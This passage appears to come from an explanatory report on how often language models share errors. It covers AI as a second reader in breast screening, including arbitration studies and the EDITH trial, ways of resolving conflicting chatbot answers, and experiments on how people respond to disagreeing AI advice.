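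Whether a second model catches the first one's errors depends on its accuracy as well as its independence. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In Kohli's study, pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of 0.44, not much above the 0.39 for pairs from different developers, so a different developer is weak evidence of independence. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

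Error correlations are even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Other research typically finds 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The 0.77 should not go into the formula above, because an error here is the difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

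#### Errors that every model makes

More than two models can be compared, but every model may get some of the same questions wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) and on 12.7% of graduate-level science questions without answer options.

Correlations between pairs of models cannot predict the share of questions that all the models get wrong. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two wrong. In one case, no model misses the first question, and a different pair misses each of the other three. In another, a different model misses each of the first three questions, and all three miss the fourth. Every pair shares exactly one error in both cases, but all three models miss the same question only in the second. On the mathematics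 problems, Chen found that a statistical model built from the pairwise correlations predicted less than half the actual number of shared failures.

A user could still receive a useful flag on some of those questions, because models that are all wrong can give different answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for cases where every model gives the same wrong answer. These are the only errors that comparing the models cannot reveal.

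On the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer. So in about 90% of the cases where the vote was wrong, some model had given the right answer, and a flag for any dissent would have appeared. The flag would also have appeared on many questions that the majority got right.

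### Which second source shares the fewest errors?

A second answer from the same model to the same prompt is likely to share the most errors with the first, because only the random sampling changes. Comparing the two can expose errors the model makes inconsistently, but almost no others.

A reworded prompt can also reveal errors that depend on the phrasing or the order of the options. It can remove a false premise too, if the user knows to question it. But many errors survive rewording. The students in Ding's study wrote their own prompts, and on 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who asked. Usually only two or three students asked each question, so some of these errors might not have persisted across more prompts.

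Giving the same model relevant documents changes the information it works from. This should help most with outdated or missing facts, such as a dose that has changed, and least when the model misreads the document or the document is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends better models or grounding (basing answers on source documents) over consensus between models. The case for placing documents above rewording rests mainly on this reasoning, because we lack direct measurements of how many errors a model repeats after it receives documents.

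Another model has different training and often different tendencies, and the evidence that it catches repeated errors is much stronger. Documents are sometimes the better check, though. If a drug's dose changed after two models were trained, both may give the old dose, while the current leaflet would give the new one. For a mistake in reasoning, a second model is probably better.

A knowledgeable person who answers separately is likely to share the fewest errors with a model. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison of physicians and language models on 2,133 written patient cases, in which physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than two models' errors differed from each other. Kohli estimates that ten human answers to the sentence task were worth about four to six independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models' answers. People's errors are not fully independent either,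 as radiologists' shared misses show. People and models probably also share some errors, because models learn from human writing and may absorb the same misconceptions. Amoei and colleagues note that in breast screening, tumours that are hard for radiologists tend to be hard for AI as well.

This advantage can disappear if one source sees the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a trial in which a clinician and a model each listed possible diagnoses. The model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the model answered first, and in 48% when it answered after the clinician. A user who pastes one chatbot's answer into another and asks whether it is right may lose independence in the same way, so it is safer to send the second chatbot only the original question.

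## Who settles a disagreement, and what if nobody can?

When two readers disagree about a mammogram, a screening programme passes the case to people who can gather more information. In Germany, if either reader finds a mammogram suspicious, both readers and a head radiologist discuss it at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, they recall the woman for further examination, which can include ultrasound, magnified views or MRI, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

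Arbitrators are experts, and they can often compare the new images with those from an earlier round. A shadow that has looked the same for three years is usually less worrying than a new one. Arbitrators also only have to decide whether the finding needs another test, not whether the woman has cancer. Biopsies and later screening rounds then give them feedback on their decisions.

Someone with two conflicting chatbot answers about a painkiller usually can't judge the pharmacology and has no test to show which answer was right. Feedback is poor too, because many people who take an extra dose by mistake feel fine afterwards and conclude the advice was good. Lay users know things the chatbot doesn't, such as when they took their last dose and what else they have taken, but they may not realise that these facts matter.

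### When one of the two readers is an AI

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied how arbitrators handle an AI's opinion. They selected 50,000 women screened at two London centres, mostly in 2016, and excluded about 9%, nearly all because their images did not meet the requirements of the AI, a Google system. They compared two arms for the remaining 45,602 women. The human arm used the two original readers' recorded decisions, and the AI arm replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's.

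The human arm produced 3,449 cases for arbitration and the AI arm 5,283, or 8,732 in total. Some were not disagreements, because one of the centres arbitrates every recall. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, made new decisions on all of these cases. They saw the current images, any from the previous round, and the human readers' notes. In the AI arm they also saw boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, but not how suspicious it had rated each one.

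After arbitration, the AI arm was noninferior to the human arm, meaning the data ruled out its being worse by more than a preset margin of five percentage points. The AI arm identified 49.2% of cancers and the human arm 48.0%. Both figures are low because the total includes every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including many that nobody could have seen at the time. The AI arm correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women and the human arm 96.5%. Five points is a lax limit for false alarms, since it allows nearly 50 more per 1,000 women, but the AI arm had slightly fewer than the human arm.

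In the table, a woman counts as marked before arbitration if either reader marked her.

| Group | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 352 cancers found at the original screening, marked | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| 136 interval cancers, marked | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| 235 cancers found at the next screening, marked | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
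| 44,879 healthy women, correctly cleared | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 124 of the 371 women whose cancers were found later, and the human arm had flagged about 51. After arbitration, the numbers were 31 and 21, so the arbitrators had removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early.

They were right about 96% of the time when they overruled the AI, which they did for 2,307 healthy women and 93 women with cancer. Of the 93 cancers, the programme had found 13 at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next round. In their discussions, Norwegian radiologists also dismissed some women who later turned out to have cancer.

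It is hard to blame the arbitrators for some of the 93 cases. The location of the cancer was known for 84 of the women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked only the wrong place, so an arbitrator who dismissed the mark was right that the spot was harmless. In 24 others, the AI had marked only the cancer, and two experts still rejected the mark.

Earlier images may have contributed to these rejections. Three quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of all the women in the AI arm's arbitrations, and the arbitrators often said the older images had changed their decision. The AI doesn't use earlier images. Warren and colleagues suggest that seeing no change may have wrongly reassured the arbitrators, or that they could not see why the AI had marked the area. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI. Warren and colleagues propose showing readers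 how the AI's past marks turned out, so that they can learn when to trust it.

Arbitration is also a reading, so a second panel may reach a different result. In the human arm, the new arbitrators dismissed about 26 of the 352 cancers the programme had originally found, although they had the same two readers' opinions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because a cancer counts as found at screening only if the original programme recalled the woman. They also worked outside normal hours, and their decisions could not affect anyone's care.

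### More flags mean more work for the arbitrators

A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), used the same AI on the scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The AI alone marked 54.1% of cancers over 39 months, while the first human reader marked 43.7%. The AI correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, slightly fewer than the reader's 95.2%. It marked a quarter of the interval cancers, but it marked exactly the right place in only 58% of those.

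In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI raised cancer detection by 18–20%, depending on which cases a service arbitrates. The simulation did not include arbitrators responding to the AI's marks. When Warren and colleagues included real arbitrators, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the simulated benefit therefore depends on whether people believe the AI when it is right.

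Both studies found that an AI reader saves work overall but creates more cases to settle. At the London centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the share of women whose cases needed arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. At the centre that arbitrates every recall, it rose from 11.3% to 13.8%. Total reading time still fell by 36% and 44%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. An earlier simulation with 275,900 cases, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, put the rise in arbitration at 3.3% to 12.3%.

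The number of disagreements also depends on how well the AI's threshold suits the place where it is used. Kelly and colleagues tested this at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, where the AI read 9,266 women's mammograms without influencing their care. With a threshold based on scans from about 2016, the AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The high AI rates probably had several causes, which included newer X-ray machines and changes in how people read scans. After about two weeks the researchers reset the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. If the AI's results had counted, the original threshold would have sent the arbitrators a large number of false alarms.

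#### Checking reports that a radiologist has already signed

An AI can also check a radiologist's work after the report is complete. Topff and colleagues tested a system that compared chest X-rays with their signed reports and flagged possible omissions. The AI gives no suggestions while the radiologist is reading, according to the European Society of Radiology's summary, *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*. The radiologist therefore forms a first opinion independently of the AI.

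The system examined 25,104 X-rays and found a discrepancy in 5,289, or 21%. An outside radiologist reviewed these and judged that 47 involved a clinically relevant miss. The hospitals' own radiologists agreed on 35, or 0.1% of all the X-rays. Most of the 35 were lung nodules, and six were pneumothoraces. So the outside radiologist reviewed about 150 flagged X-rays for each confirmed miss, and the hospitals' radiologists disagreed with roughly a quarter of the 47 judgments.

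The 35 patients may have benefited considerably, and checking one X-ray takes little time. But the flags were useful only because a radiologist sorted them. If the system had sent all 5,289 flags directly to patients, more than 99% of the recipients would have been warned when there was no confirmed miss.

Breast screening offers an example with fewer flags. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, an AI flagged cases for an additional human reading. This added 7–11% more readings at that step and 4–6% more reading work overall. The additional readings found extra cancers, most of which were invasive and nearly half of which measured 10 mm or less, with few or no unnecessary recalls.

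### The EDITH trial

The London studies looked back at old scans or ran the AI without acting on its results. EDITH, a randomised trial in the UK's breast screening programme, will use AI in actual care. Recruitment had begun by early December 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, reported that Cambridge University Hospitals was the first of 30 planned sites. The trial has no results yet.

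The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out a plan for 660,000 women and three arrangements, which each centre will assign at random by clinic day:

- Two human experts read the images, as now.
- One expert reads them, and the AI then looks for cancers that the expert missed.
- The AI reads first. One expert reads the images it rates as low-risk and two read those it rates as high-risk, all with the AI's result in view.

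In all three, disagreements about recall go to a human arbitrator or panel. Images with a very high AI score go there even if nobody disagrees. For a short start-up period after a centre joins, two experts read as usual and may also consider the AI's result, according to a patient leaflet from the University of Warwick (2026).

The trial will test whether AI finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women. It allows at most two more recalls per 1,000 (0.2 percentage points), a far stricter limit than the five percentage points in the London study. The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. Enrolment is due to run until November 2028, and the final analysis needs a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up, so the number of cancers the arbitrators wrongly dismissed probably won't be known until late 2031 or later.

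### Majority vote

Nobody plans to convene a panel of experts each time two chatbot answers conflict. The easiest substitute is to sample several answers and take a vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues popularized this method in their 2022 paper *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model work through each problem many times and kept the most common final answer, which raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by up to 17.9 percentage points. They reasoned that a problem often has several correct routes to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different answers.

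A vote only gives a better estimate of which answer the model gives most often, and adds no information about the question. If there are two possible answers and each sample has the same probability of being right, the effect is as follows.

| Chance that one sample is right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 15 right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
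| 20% | 6% | 0.4% |

Taking a majority vote among repeated answers improves accuracy on questions the model tends to get right and reduces it on questions the model tends to get wrong, and the user can't tell which kind they have asked.

Suppose someone took a cold remedy an hour ago and asks whether they can now take two paracetamol tablets. Four of five sampled answers are "yes", on the grounds that the person has had no tablets today. The fifth is "no", because the cold remedy already contains a full dose of paracetamol. The fifth is right, but a majority vote returns "yes". Worse, the user never sees the reason for the "no", which they could have checked on the packet.

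Detecting a conflict does not resolve it. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, taking five samples would flag about 94 of the 100 questions that the model gets right half the time. Voting would still give the wrong answer to about 50 of those 100, and to the 50 questions on which the model always repeats its error, so the user would receive as many wrong answers as without voting.

The vote worked well in 2022 partly because wrong answers tended to differ from one another. Althoubi's results suggest that this advantage shrinks in reasoning models, whose remaining errors match more often. A vote among different models has a milder form of the same weakness. For example, it was less accurate than the best single model on the Colombian law test.

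### A model as judge

Developers can also ask a model to judge the conflicting answers and choose one. Unlike a vote, a judge can weigh the reasons. If it reads all five answers about the cold remedy, it may notice that the fifth mentions an ingredient the others missed. This can work even when the judge is the same model that wrote the answers, because a model may fail to bring up a fact unprompted and still recognise it as correct.

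A judge from the same model, though, can draw only on knowledge that was already available for the first answers. If the model has learned an outdated dose, the judge will probably prefer the answer that gives it. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that models are worse at recognising their self-consistent errors than their inconsistent ones.

A different model has different training, but it may not be neutral. Goel and colleagues also found that model judges tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them.

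Users who see only the judge's choice also can't tell that the answers conflicted. Even if the judge picks correctly in 80 of 100 conflicts, the other 20 users receive a wrong answer with no warning. In a screening programme, both readings stay on record, so someone can later examine what the arbitrator dismissed.

### A search for sources

Unlike a vote or a judge, a search can supply a document that the model did not write. The leaflet for the cold remedy lists its ingredients, and the leaflet for the tablets warns against combining them with other products that contain paracetamol. Either leaflet would settle the conflict, and many lay users could find the answer by reading carefully, without medical knowledge.

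Searching does little good if the same mistake guides the search. A model that has overlooked the cold remedy will search for the time between paracetamol doses, find a correct page about it, and answer "yes" with a citation to a reputable source. It may also misread a page, or pick whichever page supports its first answer. If it has no web access and produces references from memory, it adds no new information, and some of the references may not exist.

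Searching does not guarantee stable answers either. OpenEvidence, the medical-literature tool in *User Beware*, gave different doses for kidney patients from one try to the next. A lay user could not easily settle those conflicts from the sources, because choosing the right dose requires a measure of kidney function and knowing how to apply it.

So a source check is most useful when the user can open the document and find the sentence that settles the disagreement. A flag could help by showing exactly where the answers differ, such as on whether the remedy contains paracetamol, so that the user knows what to look up.

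### Referral to a professional

A pharmacist is the closest equivalent to a screening arbitrator that most lay users can reach. Pharmacists know the subject and can ask for the missing facts, such as the time, the other medicines and any liver disease. A doctor can also examine the person, consult their records or order a blood test. Some of this information isn't in any document a model could search.

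If the model decides when to refer users, it won't refer them when it is confident in a wrong answer. If it repeats the same wrong answer each time, there is also no disagreement to flag. Having the chatbot play a pharmacist doesn't help either, because the role gives it no new knowledge. A fixed rule, such as ending every answer about combining medicines with the pharmacist's number, would not depend on the model's confidence, but it would produce many needless calls.

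The number of calls matters because professionals' time is scarce. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* warned that the EDITH trial, which is meant to reduce reading work, will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists. Referring AI answers to professionals would add work. In the earlier example, a model makes 50 errors per 1,000 answers, and the system flags 38 of them along with 286 correct answers. If every flag led to a five-minute call, pharmacists would spend 27 hours correcting 38 mistakes. That might be worthwhile for questions about medicine doses, but it would not be for most everyday questions. Users who wait on the phone only to learn that the AI's answer was correct may also ignore the next flag.

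### A flag with no next step

If the user has nobody to ask and nothing to look up, a flag can still give them reason not to rely on the answer. Suppose two answers conflict and each has a 50% chance of being the right one. A user who sees both and picks one will be right half the time, and so will a user who received only one of them with no flag. The flag makes the first user more aware of the risk but doesn't help them choose the right answer.

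The flag becomes useful if there is a third option that is acceptable whichever answer is right. With the painkiller, the user can wait a few hours and put up with some pain. With a new and severe chest pain, waiting is dangerous, and the user should call an ambulance even if one of the answers was reassuring. Sometimes there is no such option. For example, a kidney patient who needs an antibiotic may be harmed by too much, too little or none.

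Even when users can safely ignore flagged answers, they lose correct answers as well as wrong ones. In the example with 38 flagged errors and 286 flagged correct answers, ignoring every flagged answer is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer does at least 7.5 times as much harm as going without a right one. For GPT-4o on Wienholt and colleagues' medical images, 371 of 527 flagged answers were wrong, so ignoring them all would be worthwhile even if acting on a wrong answer did less than half as much harm as going without a right one.

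## What do people do when shown conflicting answers?

Researchers have mostly tested whether conflicting answers make people trust or follow an AI less, and sometimes whether people end up with the right answer. They have rarely measured whether people look for help.

### One, two or three passages

In *One vs. Many* (2024), Lee, Son and colleagues asked 252 British and American adults which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers had ChatGPT write a passage for each country, edited the two so their details matched, and had ChatGPT paraphrase them. Conflicting passages therefore resembled repeated answers from one model.

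Participants could not search for the answer, and only about 20% of people in a pilot had known or guessed it. Most therefore had to rely on the passages alone, as a lay user would.

In the paper, people who read conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable than did those who read agreeing ones. The average drop was small, at 0.16 standard deviations. One participant asked, "How do you know which one is accurate?" A minority thought the AI still understood the subject because its reasoning sounded sensible.

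The effect on comprehension is less certain. Participants answered three questions about what they had read, including which country had the most laureates. Average scores were similar whether the passages agreed or conflicted. After adjusting for the share of correct passages and their order, Lee and colleagues report that conflict raised comprehension by 0.13 standard deviations. They found a clear benefit for two passages but not for three. But passages conflict only when some are right and others wrong, so the share of correct passages determines whether there is a conflict. The adjustment therefore can't separate the benefit of noticing a conflict from that of seeing at least one correct passage.

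Order mattered too. Participants were less likely to name the right country if the first passage they read was wrong.

Lee and colleagues also resampled their data to simulate AI models that were right between 50% and 98% of the time. Two passages improved comprehension over one at every level of accuracy, while three reduced it unless the model was almost always right. Many people who read three passages seem to have followed the majority. Following the majority should help when the model is usually right, so the researchers suspect that the extra reading led people to skim. These results all come from one question about Nobel prizes, and the difference between two passages and three might not hold for other questions.

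The paper also reports how many people switched from their own answer to the one most passages gave. The table combines the paper's figures for two and three agreeing passages.

| Change of answer | All passages agreed | One of three dissented |
|---|---|---|
| From right to wrong | 15 of 16 (94%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| From wrong to right | 25 of 26 (96%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |

A dissenting passage made people about 25 percentage points more likely to keep their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. The groups are small, especially in the first row, but there is no sign that the conflict helped people recognise the correct passage. Some participants said they chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that matched what they already believed.

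### A contradiction inside one answer

A single answer can also contradict itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no style questions, each with one answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

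| What came with the answer | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people followed wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by 6 percentage points and reduced reliance on wrong ones by 10.

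Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. Otherwise, they gave the right answer.

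This contrast is weaker evidence than the comparison of sources and explanations, because the contradictions arose naturally in three questions and were not randomly assigned. Those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so the study can't show whether a contradiction would also make people less likely to accept a right answer.

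The three contradictions were also unusually easy to resolve, because each explanation contained the fact that refuted its own answer. A reader could see that 213 million is about half of 430 million. Most people still followed the wrong answer. A user who gets only "yes" from one chatbot reply and "no" from another has much less information for deciding which is right.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) also tested how much people relied on an AI called Theta. Participants relied less on its inconsistent responses, following them about 62% of the time. But the study found no evidence that they relied less on wrong responses than on right ones.

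### Ten or more answers at once

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people, nearly all graduate students, three displays of GPT-4 output: one answer, ten answers to the same question, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. Neither the number of answers nor the highlighting had a statistically significant effect on workload, trust or how human the AI seemed. With so few participants, the study could have missed any effect that wasn't large.

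Participants in the interviews interpreted disagreement very differently. Five had a logic puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. In a set of ten answers that the paper reproduces, eight began by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the oldest in her family. Only two began with the right answer, Clarissa. A majority vote would have picked the wrong answer, although a participant could check it by working through the puzzle. One participant said the different answers made it clear that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, whose question was who invented the light bulb, took the variety as a sign that the model was knowledgeable.

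Participants were more welcoming of different answers when the advice was about work-life balance. One said that seeing more responses increased trust because there was always something to approve of. Picking the answer one hoped for may be harmless when choosing a hobby, but it could be dangerous when asking about a medicine.

*RELIC* (2023) describes an interface that shows how many other samples support or contradict each claim in an answer. Ten people used it to correct a biography of the designer Don Featherstone. They all said the number of supporting samples was their most important cue, but they disagreed about what to do with a claim that most samples didn't mention. Some deleted it, while others kept it if nothing contradicted it or if it seemed plausible.

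Several participants dealt with conflicts by making the text less specific. When the samples named different towns in Massachusetts as Featherstone's birthplace, two people changed the text to "Massachusetts". This is sensible when the user doesn't know which answer is right, but it doesn't work when they need a precise figure, such as a dose.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the interface made people more accurate. It revealed these strategies, but ten participants are too few to establish how common they are. All ten said they would never deliberately ask an ordinary chatbot the same question several times and compare the answers. One called doing this "mentally intensive".

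People may also miss differences when they do compare answers. In *What's the Difference?* (2025), 50 people looked for a systematic difference between two groups of ten short AI-written texts. They struggled to tell it from random variation, and did better when shown a pattern of words that marked it. Two answers that give different doses should be easier to compare, unless the doses are buried in long paragraphs. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024), which introduced the highlighting that Swoopes and colleagues used, reports that users usually need little support to read fewer than ten responses.

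### Advice from several AIs

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people in Japan responded to panels of one, three or five AIs. Each participant judged 50 cases of one type: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet their partner again. Participants answered, saw the AIs' predictions and reasons, and answered again. The main experiment had 260 participants. Another 88 saw panels with human names and faces, which made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

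The AIs were decision trees, which are simple prediction programs, built from different random selections of the same data. GPT-4o wrote out the reasons for their predictions. Each AI was right in 70% of cases, and participants were right in 64% before seeing any advice. Participants could judge the same facts as the AIs but had no way to look up the true outcome.

On two of the tasks, three AIs helped people slightly more than one did. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. Accuracy on the reoffending task did not differ significantly between three AIs and one, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

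The table shows what people did when their first answer conflicted with the AI or with the majority of a three-AI panel.

| Response and task | One AI | Three AIs, all agreeing | Three AIs, two against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice: income | 49% | 21% | 60% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice: reoffending | 73% | 42% | 75% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice: dating | 56% | 32% | 65% |
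| Switched to the right advice: income | 59% | 90% | 46% |
| Switched to the right advice: reoffending | 36% | 54% | 31% |
| Switched to the right advice: dating | 42% | 59% | 37% |

When an AI on the panel dissented, people who were already right were more likely to stay right, but people who were wrong were less likely to accept the correction. Participants who initially disagreed with the majority ended up right 47–51% of the time when the panel was split and 53–57% of the time when it was unanimous. Unanimous panels were more often correct, which may explain part of that gap.

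With five AIs, advice improved people's accuracy when the panel split four to one, but not when it split three to two. People's confidence also fell after a three-to-two split on the income and reoffending tasks, which suggests they noticed the uncertainty even though it didn't help them choose better.

### Does agreement make a wrong answer more convincing?

On the income task, people who had the right answer kept it 49% of the time when one AI gave a wrong answer, but only 21% of the time when three AIs all did. The drop was similar on the other tasks. This is the clearest evidence that an error can be more persuasive when AIs agree on it.

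The drop may overstate the effect of agreement, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not choose which cases all three AIs would agree on. A case that misleads three AIs may itself be misleading, so people who first answered it correctly may have been less sure of their answer. The AIs also differed in a way that repeated samples from one model do not, since each AI came from a different selection of data.

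There is very little direct evidence on how people respond to conflicting answers from one model. In *One vs. Many*, all three people who started with the right answer and read one wrong passage changed their answer. So did all seven who read two wrong passages and eight of the nine who read three. Because a single wrong passage persuaded everyone who read it, the experiment could not show whether extra passages made the error more convincing. Testing that would require more people and a question on which one wrong answer persuades only some of them.

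Smaller studies suggest that repetition increases trust. One participant in the study by Swoopes and colleagues said that getting the same response ten times was a sign that the model was drawing on a reliable source. However, models also repeat some of their errors.

*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested agreement by assigning positions to AI agents. The 127 participants discussed factual statements and policy questions in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. In one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. In a third, one agent opposed the participant from the start, and the two supporting agents switched sides later.

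On the factual statements, people facing three opponents changed their opinions fastest and most, by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations more than the group in which agents switched sides. Midway through the discussion, they had also gained 0.67 to 0.80 standard deviations more confidence than people facing one opponent. In the group where agents switched sides, confidence rose later and ended 0.77 standard deviations above that of people facing one opponent.

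The experiment measured whether people changed their opinions, but not whether their final opinions were correct. It also varied opposition and support together, because people with only one agent against them had two on their side. The agents' agreement was not evidence that they were right, since the researchers had assigned it and all three agents used the same model. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held more firmly to their own view.

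In Solomon Asch's well-known experiments of the 1950s, people judged which of three lines matched another. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recounts that participants went along with a unanimous, obviously wrong group about a third of the time, and that one ally who gave the right answer weakened the pressure. Results with robots have been mixed. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), one robot version of Asch's test found no significant conformity, another did, and a third found that children conformed while adults tended to resist. These results may not carry over to chatbots, because people can see which lines match but often have no independent way to judge a medical answer.

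### Trusting less without choosing better

In a preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of splitting AI advice into parts that could disagree. The displays changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. The AI was right on 75% of trials, so anyone who followed it less often, regardless of whether it was right, rejected three right answers for every wrong one.

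Confidence scores have a similar limitation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which such scores brought users' trust closer to the AI's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. If ten answers each have a 70% chance of being right, about three are probably wrong, but the user can't tell from the scores which ones.

A disagreement flag can still help, provided it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose users reject an extra 25% of flagged answers, whether right or wrong, roughly the effect of a dissenting passage in *One vs. Many*. In the earlier test of GPT-4o on medical images, the more sensitive threshold flagged 371 wrong answers and 156 right ones per 1,000, so users would reject about 93 more wrong answers and 39 more right ones. In the earlier example of a model with only 50 errors per 1,000,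 they would reject about 10 more wrong answers and 72 more right ones.

All of the benefit in this example comes from where the flags appear. Users would lose fewer right answers if they could also tell which flagged answers were wrong, but the experiments give little reason to expect that people can do this without other information.

### When human experts disagree

In *Conflict Aversion*, Smithson (1999) found that people generally prefer two experts who agree that an answer is uncertain to two who contradict each other, and regard the contradicting experts as less credible, even when both pairs give equivalent information. For example, two doctors might both say that a pain will last between two and six days, or one might say two days and the other six.

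Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, found that people treated imprecise advice differently from conflicting advice. People also gave extra weight to advisers who expressed certainty. If the same happens with chatbots, a user who sees a confident "yes" and a cautious "no" may favour the "yes" because of its tone.

In research that Tsuchiya and Baba review, people also preferred choosing one opinion to combining several, but they rarely did better than a simple average. Averaging two conflicting doses, however, could be unsafe. In the same research, people gave too much weight to their own estimates. Disagreement sometimes improved their accuracy, but it could also lower their confidence and cause confusion.

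Conflicting health advice may lead people to give up on advice altogether. *The Effect of Conflicting Medication Information and Physician Support on Medication Adherence for Chronically Ill Patients* (Carpenter et al., 2010) surveyed people with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, and found that those who had received conflicting information about their medicines tended to take them less reliably. *Adverse Outcomes Associated With Media Exposure to Contradictory Nutrition Messages* (Nagler, 2014) found that people who saw more contradictory news about foods such as wine, fish and coffee were more confused about what to eat. People who were more confused also tended to have more doubts about undisputed advice, such as eating vegetables and exercising.

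Both studies are surveys, so they can't prove that the conflict caused the behaviour. People who already doubt their treatment may look for more information and find more contradictions. But the surveys suggest that repeated conflicts could make users distrust good advice as well, a risk that short experiments with chatbots can't detect.

### Do people look for help?

None of the chatbot experiments measured whether people called a pharmacist or a doctor. The closest evidence is about whether people asked more questions or opened sources.

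Before their main experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. People who noticed inconsistencies often asked follow-up questions. One person saw ChatGPT give two different years for the debut of Tesla's first car and reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions. But when the researchers had everyone attempt the questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, people changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

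Checking sources helped more often than other strategies. Across both attempts, participants gave a right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times, and they had checked a source in 7 of those cases. In the other 4, they used strategies such as asking ChatGPT repeatedly about one piece of information.

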